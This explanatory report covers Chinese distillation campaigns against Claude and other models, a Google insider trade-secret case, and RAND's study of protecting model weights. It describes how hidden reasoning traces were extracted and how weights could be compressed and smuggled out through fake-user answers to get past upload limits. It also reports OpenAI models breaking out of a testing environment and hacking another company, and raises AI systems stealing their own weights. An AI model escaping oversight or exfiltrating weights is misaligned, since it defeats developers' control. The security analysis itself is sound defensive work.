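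This know-how is therefore useful to a thief who has money and engineers but can't get enough of the best chips, or has never run so many at once. Some Chinese companies are in that position. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) notes that US restrictions limit China's access to advanced GPUs and that Chinese companies are increasingly exploring domestic ones. Such a thief may also gain more from infrastructure know-how than from a set of weights, because a more efficient cluster makes every later training run cheaper.

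The seven categories would not have been equally useful. Exploiting the TPU and SmartNIC specifications would require a chip-design team and a factory willing to make the chips. The GPU documents were probably the closest to practical use, because they concern hardware that other companies can buy, and Ding's plan at Rongshu was to buy Nvidia GPUs. But even the GPU documents described systems built for Google. One Chinese company that turned Ding down for a job said Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that Google engineers might struggle elsewhere, and Google's documents could be hard to use elsewhere for the same reason.

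Zhisuan lacked the staff and money to overcome these obstacles. It had two full-time employees and one part-time one, and MiraclePlus's standard investment was $300,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips. Its list of prospective customers included some much better equipped organisations, such as Sugon, a state-owned supercomputing company, and a research institute of China Mobile. According to the Justice Department, the trial evidence also showed that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. These organisations might have benefited from the documents within a year or two, though nobody has shown that they received any.

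It is also uncertain how long the documents would have stayed valuable. Specifications for one generation of chips lose much of their worth when the next arrives. Methods for coordinating thousands of chips probably last longer, because they can carry over to new hardware.

### Other departures and other spies

In a similar earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Google's self-driving car programme. The Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records a fine of $95,000 and restitution of $756,499.22. Levandowski admitted one of 33 counts but received a longer sentence than Ding did for seven, so the number of counts is evidently a poor guide to how seriously a court will treat a theft.

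In both prosecutions, the employees had legitimate access to what they took. Ding left a trail of dated files that he would not have left if he had relied on memory alone, and his reply to Yuan suggests that he understood this.

Foreign intelligence services are a separate concern. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. No court has found that Ding worked for such a service, so his case is weak evidence about how they operate, but it is better evidence about the defences they would face. RAND places insiders like Ding in OC3, the middle of its attacker classes. Ding promoted his plans on a stage in Beijing, yet Google learned of them only when someone else told it, about nineteen months after his first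 upload.

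## Copying Claude, GPT and Gemini through their answers, 2024 to 2026

Ding could copy Google's documents because he worked at Google. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, requires neither an insider nor a break-in, because developers sell those answers to customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the American companies behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on an enormous scale. Anthropic has published the most detail, and in September 2026 three US agencies made the same accusation. Several researchers doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress, and some object to calling it theft.

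### How a model learns from another model's answers

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training language models, distinguishes two meanings of distillation. In the technical sense, the student model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as the smaller Apertus models did. In everyday use, the student trains on text the teacher has written. Outsiders can do only the second with Claude or GPT. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, the newsletter of Olmo 3 researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that the developers don't give customers the information that the technical method requires.

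A company that wants its model to be better at fixing software bugs can send thousands of bug reports to Claude and save the answers, along with as much of Claude's reasoning as it can get. It discards the bad answers, then trains its own model to predict the remaining text one token at a time, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning traces are the valuable part. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without them would be very hard to train on. The company's model also picks up Claude's verbal habits, and Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

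A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks or grading the student model's attempts. But Lambert says most distillation consists of using a strong model to process and clean data the company already has.

None of this gives the company the teacher's weights, architecture or code. Helen Toner said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". The company still needs a capable base model and has to do most of its own reinforcement learning, because the student must learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing power. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models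 through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's output, and Lambert writes that open projects, including Olmo, have struggled to use the strongest models. A smaller model often works better, for reasons that are hard to predict. Distillation therefore takes research skill as well as access to the teacher model.

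A model trained on Claude's answers can learn to solve problems like Claude without learning to refuse the requests that Claude refuses. Anthropic found in experiments that such a model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

### What Anthropic found

Accusations against DeepSeek began in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 and OpenAI alleged that it had extracted reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers. In February 2026, all three American developers reported further attempts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. According to Lawfare, Google described an operation that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini.

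Anthropic's figures were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

- DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000 exchanges. It sought reasoning on a wide range of tasks, had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks the replies were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored subjects.
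- Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million. It wanted Claude's skill at coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct its reasoning traces.
- MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, nearly all of them about coding and the use of software tools.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic says it identified the customers behind those accounts with high confidence, using technical data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

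Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The speed of the switch indicates that MiniMax had a working system for turning answers into training data and expected a newer model's answers to be more valuable.

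The reported numbers soon grew. On June 10, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. According to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's count in the letter was 28.8 million exchanges, made through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the total for Alibaba and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

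| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
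| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable, and Alibaba's June and September figures overlap. The counts also mix several activities. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work, such as helping to build RL environments. Even so, DeepSeek's average daily traffic in July was more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

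#### Reasoning traces and other people's conversations

Most of the campaigns described in September targeted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic withholds the raw traces, but Alibaba instructed Claude to write out its reasoning as part of its answers, and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude reveal reasoning from earlier sessions. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would expose the traces. The vast majority failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

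Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude without showing the users the results.

Real requests are useful because, as Lambert points out, good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. But relaying them also sent the customers' secrets to an American company. For example, DeepSeek passed Anthropic working login details for a Russian government database.

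SenseTime's purchases are evidence of a market in stolen answers. Some resellers save the conversations that pass through their accounts and sell them to AI companies, so a reseller can profit without being able to train a model.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check its logs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents provides some independent support for the general picture. Reuters found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

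### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Unlike Anthropic's list of seven companies, theirs includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

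The agencies went further than Anthropic, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. They recommended that American developers watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and usage patterns, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The agencies also advised developers to share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers and resellers.

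Some of the details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the twelve came out after DeepSeek had released both the original V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025. Claude 3.7, for example, appeared in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July.

The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 toward the end of the year. Data from Claude 3.7 could have gone into any of these. But the agencies describe R1 as released in early 2025, which suggests the original version, and later versions wouldn't explain the dates given for the collection. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so nobody outside their developers could have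 distilled them by the middle of the year. Either DeepSeek collected data for longer than the agencies state, or their list of models is wrong. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't the exact names of any OpenAI models.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Fable 5 became public on July 1, 2026, about two weeks before K3. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that two weeks might be enough to add some late training data, but most of the training for so large a model must have been finished by then. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and it names Zhipu, not Moonshot, as the company targeting the model.

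These errors make the advisory weak evidence about which data trained which model. The distillation may still have happened, and the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish.

The argument for "critical core" is weaker still, because the agencies infer it from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. They cite billions of tokens. For comparison, OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion, and Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6 on 30 trillion before fine-tuning. A large volume of answers is good evidence that a company found them useful, but it doesn't show how good the company's model would have been without them.

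### What 13 million answers would cost

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. In its technical report, DeepSeek says the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research. But the agencies raise a fair question about how much the distilled answers would add to the cost.

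MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a convenient example. At list price, the bill would be:

cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which is reasonable for coding tasks with long reasoning. A blog post at portfolio-thuan.pages.dev (2026) uses a price of $5 to $15 per million tokens and puts the cost of all 16 million exchanges at $80,000 to $240,000, but that implies only about 1,000 tokens per exchange.

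| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost at $5 per million | Cost at $15 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 billion | $65,000 | $195,000 |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | $650,000 | $1.95 million |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | $1.6 million | $4.9 million |

On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax's answers were worth roughly $650,000 to $4.9 million at list price. The figure depends on the mix of tokens, because developers charge less for those a customer sends than for those the model writes. MiniMax may have paid much less. The agencies describe companies sharing premium subscriptions among many developers, and Anthropic found resellers using stolen credit cards and access keys, whose owners would have been billed instead.

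Toner puts the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The answers would cost between 0.7% and 5% of a $100 million budget. They would be a much larger expense relative to a single stage of training, since Xiaomi's whole reinforcement-learning run cost $2.6 million. Larger campaigns would also cost far more. On the same assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million to $57 million, enough to justify considerable effort to get a discount.

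A company that buys answers still has to pay for its own training. But money may not be the main constraint for Chinese companies. Lambert notes that some have more funding than they can spend on chips. Buying answers lets them use computing power in American data centres that they can't buy for themselves, and getting an account is much easier than smuggling thousands of chips.

### How the companies replied

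Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. GMA Network reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about a State Department cable on distillation in April. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

Moonshot staff responded in July, after Kratsios accused the company of stealing American technology to build K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" after Fable's release. According to ifeng's report on *Kimi K3*, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its improvement to new architecture.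 But a company can design an original architecture and still train it partly on Claude's answers. Neither reply addresses the fake accounts or the millions of exchanges with earlier Claude models.

The Chinese government has been more forceful. The Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless, said distillation was common practice, including in the United States, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that Toner leads, translated a similar July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The centre noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries widely use the technique.

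### How much of the progress it explains

Toner accepts that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She gives at least as much weight to other factors, including the ability of Chinese scientists. Similarly, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes data from frontier models as an efficient way to give a student model its first reasoning skills, but far from the main reason for Chinese progress.

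In February Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important, because it mainly helps with fine-tuning on examples. A growing share of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning done afterwards, which the company copying the model has to do itself. He expects distillation to help most when a company enters a field where it has little data and American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics.

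The September figures weaken part of this argument. In February, Lambert could dismiss DeepSeek's campaign as a small experiment, but that is harder to say of 12 million exchanges in two weeks. Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The objection about reinforcement learning still stands, and so does the testimony of Dean Ball of OpenAI. Ball has every reason to play down a rival's work, but according to ifeng he conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

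A fair test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, but nobody has published such a test for a Chinese frontier model. Events may provide a rough substitute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, along with new US limits on overseas data centres, are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The effects of the two measures are hard to separate because both are in force at once. In a forecast about chip access, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

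Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback. He argues in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that the loss would hurt independent companies most, because large technology firms have plenty of data from their own products. On present evidence, distillation probably saves its users months of work on particular skills, especially coding and tool use. There is no proof yet that they needed it to build competitive models.

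### Whether it is theft

Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged distillation as stealing, and Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, called it a heist. Several AI experts whom Shen quotes reject that language, arguing that copyright doesn't protect a model's output. Toner describes what the American companies found as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. She adds that distillation might count as taking trade secrets by improper means if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data.

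Whether distillation counts as trade secret theft may depend on what the distiller took. Ding's lawyers contested two requirements for a trade secret, that it be secret and that its owner reasonably protect it. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret because the developer sells them to customers. Raw reasoning traces fit the definition better, because Anthropic hides them and the companies had to defeat a safeguard to get them.

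In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it conflates a standard training method with the abuse of an access system. Using false identities or stolen credit cards is wrong whatever the buyer does with the answers. But every developer trains on other models' output, and a law aimed at distillation could hurt American companies and academics who build on open models.

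Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. That was lawful because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and allows such use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it. The comparison counters the claim that distillation is wrong in itself, but not the complaint about fraud.

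### Guarding something that is for sale

A developer can keep its weights secret, but it has to send answers to customers. Anthropic looks for signs of coordinated use, bans accounts, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and shows them summaries of Claude's reasoning. Each measure has limits. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

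Toner warns that many stricter measures would flag honest customers' work by mistake. Under the agencies' proposal to alter answers, a customer whom the developer wrongly suspected would receive worse answers without knowing it.

Protecting a model's answers mostly delays copying. MiniMax's haste to switch models suggests that answers lose value when a better model to copy appears, and Lambert expected Claude's lead in using software to become less distinctive within months. But blocking an account doesn't undo earlier copying, because the model trained on the answers keeps what it learned in its weights.

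Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills is the clearest case of a defence that worked. Fable's safeguards against misuse spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One developer's defences can therefore send distillers to a competitor, which is a good argument for the information sharing that the agencies recommend. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

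## Stealing the finished model: RAND's study of model weights

Copying Claude's weights gives a thief Claude itself, whereas distillation reproduces only some of its skills. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 RAND study that introduced the attacker classes and security levels, made weights the main thing to protect in AI security. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including security staff at frontier AI companies, government security specialists and two experts on insider threats.

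### Why RAND chose the weights

The first of RAND's two reasons for concentrating on the weights is their value. Training a frontier model takes chips, data and techniques, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

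The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than most other artifacts. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or from vendors who also sell it to others. But most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file directly, so a developer can let them use the model through software that makes copying difficult. The weights also take up terabytes, and RAND expected models to keep growing, which would make theft easier to notice.

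RAND left code, data and architecture for others to study, but it doesn't claim they are unimportant. It excluded open-weight models because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach a model

The study lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
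|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to make a computer follow the attacker's instructions |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtains or guesses a legitimate user's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a less protected copy or route |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or copies a model through its answers |
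| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no network connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or blackmails staff, or gets an accomplice hired |

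RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. Distillation is one of the 38 vectors on the list, and the Chinese campaigns against Claude are an example of it. The variety matters because strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak defenses in another, so even excellent encryption won't stop an employee who has permission to decrypt the file.

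The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They judged the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker would need other methods to steal them. RAND showed the experts its provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most rated only a minority of the vectors. RAND discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

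Eight attack vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for state attackers. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled employees could overlook all eight. The experts agreed fairly well about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but much less about states, spies and physical intrusion. They also agreed that insiders were a serious danger and that nobody knew much about AI-specific attacks.

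These scores are informed guesses rather than measured success rates. They describe a poorly defended company in 2024, so they don't give the odds of stealing from Anthropic or Google today. They are more useful for finding kinds of attack that are missing from a security plan.

### What the higher security levels add

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at each security level. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of standard security practices, such as prompt software updates and strong login procedures. The requirements specific to weights become much stricter from SL3 upward.

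| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |
| Access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | Specialised hardware at every external connection | Supervision of everyone who enters |
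| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests for staff, and vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff with sensitive material |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The main aim of SL3 is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights, including the number of people with access. At SL4 the developer no longer relies on software alone at critical points and adopts confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. The experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique, though it was not ready for large-scale use in 2024. SL5 requires the same level of protection as top-secret intelligence. RAND wrote that no company could achieve this at the time and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

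Experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and whether limits on outgoing data are worthwhile. Both measures slow down a company's researchers, which puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them.

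### What a thief would gain

RAND treats the value of stolen weights as almost self-evident. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee calls hastily written, is more sceptical. It considers seven possible uses for the weights, and its discussion of the first two gives reasons not to steal them.

Banerjee doubts that a thief selling public access to a stolen model could compete with the original developer, which has more chips and lower costs per customer. The developer could also respond by releasing a better model. This argument is convincing for a public service, but a criminal could still charge a few customers extra for a model with no restrictions.

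A public service would also expose the thief. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, so its owner could recognise a stolen copy. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark hidden in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

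The weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer trained it. Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because it might repeat secrets when asked. He adds that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of those secrets already.

Banerjee doesn't mention that someone who holds the weights can also read the reasoning traces and next-token probabilities that customers can't see. The stolen model would therefore be a better teacher for distillation than the same model behind an app, and the developer couldn't stop the distillation by banning accounts. Distilling from the stolen model could help a company train its own models even if it learned nothing about how the original developer trained the stolen one.

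**A thief could remove the model's safeguards** by training it further, so that it answers requests it was trained to refuse. This is probably the most dependable use of stolen weights, since it needs neither a buyer nor a mass market. But anyone can already do this with open-weight models, some of which are quite capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

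Banerjee thinks a government might pay more than $100 million for stolen model weights, but doubts the figure because open-weight models are so close behind. That doubt is reasonable, because Sella Nevo's estimate of the savings assumes that the buyer would otherwise have trained an equivalent model, whereas many buyers could wait for a free one. A seller can also sell the same weights repeatedly, which lowers their value to a buyer who wants an advantage over other countries.

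Banerjee considers stealing a model before its release more valuable, above all if the model speeds up AI research. The thief would have a model that no customer could use yet.

An AI system might steal its own weights by copying them to computers that its developer doesn't monitor. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reports that OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. The incident makes this kind of theft more plausible, but an escaping system would have to move terabytes of data and then find enough chips to run on.

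**Publishing the weights on principle.** An activist might release a model because they believe AI should be open. Banerjee considers this very unlikely, and thinks a state would hold back to avoid diplomatic damage. Yet publishing requires less than any other use on the list, since the thief needs neither hardware nor a buyer. The two best-known leaks of model weights also ended with the files on the public internet.

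Most of the other uses require hardware. Kimi K3 needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would fill about eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each, before counting the memory for users' conversations. A well-funded criminal group could afford enough chips to run one copy. Serving a country's companies or running thousands of research agents would take a large cluster, and a government without one would gain much less from the stolen weights.

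### How long the lead lasts

The other limit is that the thief's advantage over someone who downloads a free model lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

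Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking, one of the abilities a criminal would most want. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests may be the better guide to practical ability.

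On these figures, a stolen public model would probably be better than the free alternatives for three to ten months. This is only a projection from four comparisons of past models. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model in existence is probably wider.

A stolen model may lose value sooner for a thief who wants the best one, when the developer releases its next model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2 came out about ten weeks apart. A new release matters less to a thief who wants to misuse the model, because a model that can help with a serious attack can still do so after a better one appears.

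### Limiting the data that leaves

The size of the file gives defenders an advantage they don't have when protecting emails or source code. The time needed to copy it over a network is:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A 2-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A developer that limited all outgoing data to the slower rate would have about half a year to notice the theft, and the model might be out of date before the thief had all of it.

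A thief can shorten this time by compressing the file or by splitting it among many servers.

| Permitted speed | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second on each of 100 servers | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second in total | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |

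An attacker can get around a limit on each server's outgoing data by splitting the weights across several servers, so the limit has to cover everything leaving the data centre. Compressing the weights is harder to counter than splitting them.

#### How far a thief could compress the weights

Brown and colleagues observe that a thief, unlike a developer, can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They describe this as sixteen-fold compression from the usual 16 bits per parameter, and suggest that 100-fold or more may be possible for larger models.

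The evidence for the higher figures is weak. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed to about 2.3 bits per parameter, although Brown and colleagues retrained it much less. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test the model's performance. Many developers also compress their models already, so a thief who reduced a stolen file from 4 bits per parameter to 1.15 would shrink it by a factor of about 3.5, not 16.

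Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take if the attacker had already taken control of the servers and hid the weights inside ordinary answers to fake customers. Their formula is:

days = (size of the model × compression) ÷ (data per user per day × fake users × share of the data that can hide something)

These estimates assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake users and room for hidden data in a tenth of each answer. If the service provides only text, the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each user also received one image a day, it would take 118 days without compression and less than four days with it.

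These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June used about 25,000 fake accounts, an eighth of the number that Brown and colleagues assume. With 25,000 accounts, the compressed theft would take about 1,500 days through text or 29 through images. Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the attack on any given day. At that rate, a thief working for 188 days would have an 83% chance of escaping notice. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the thief's chance of escaping notice would fall to 15%.

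#### How tight a limit could be

The limit must be high enough to serve real customers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day. The answers alone would take up about 280 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy out the whole 2-terabyte file in 16 hours. A limit of 1 megabit per second makes sense for a research system with few users, but a popular service would first have to shrink its legitimate traffic enormously.

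Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes doing this with a second, weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The protected model runs in an inner data centre, and the weaker model runs both there and outside. The weaker model predicts most of each answer, so the inner centre has to send only the corrections. In an optimistic case, this would reduce the traffic to a tenth of a bit per token. The 100 million users would then need slightly less than 1 megabit per second in total.

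*Preventing model exfiltration* gives about a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to enter the building, and about 60% that limiting uploads would at least be a useful defence. It also points out that an attacker who controls the servers can use the model there without copying it. That would still be harmful, but would end when the developer regained control.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a model's answers can shrink. Having a model rewrite its answer briefly and then compressing the result cut the answer to about 3% of its original size, which would bring the 280 megabits per second down to about 8. The researchers also had a small model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits had to leave the data centre. The small model then corrected between 7% and 72% of its mistakes, depending on the test.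 But most of the improvement came from the extra thinking. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most tests and better on two. Short rewrites are therefore the more practical way to save bandwidth for now.

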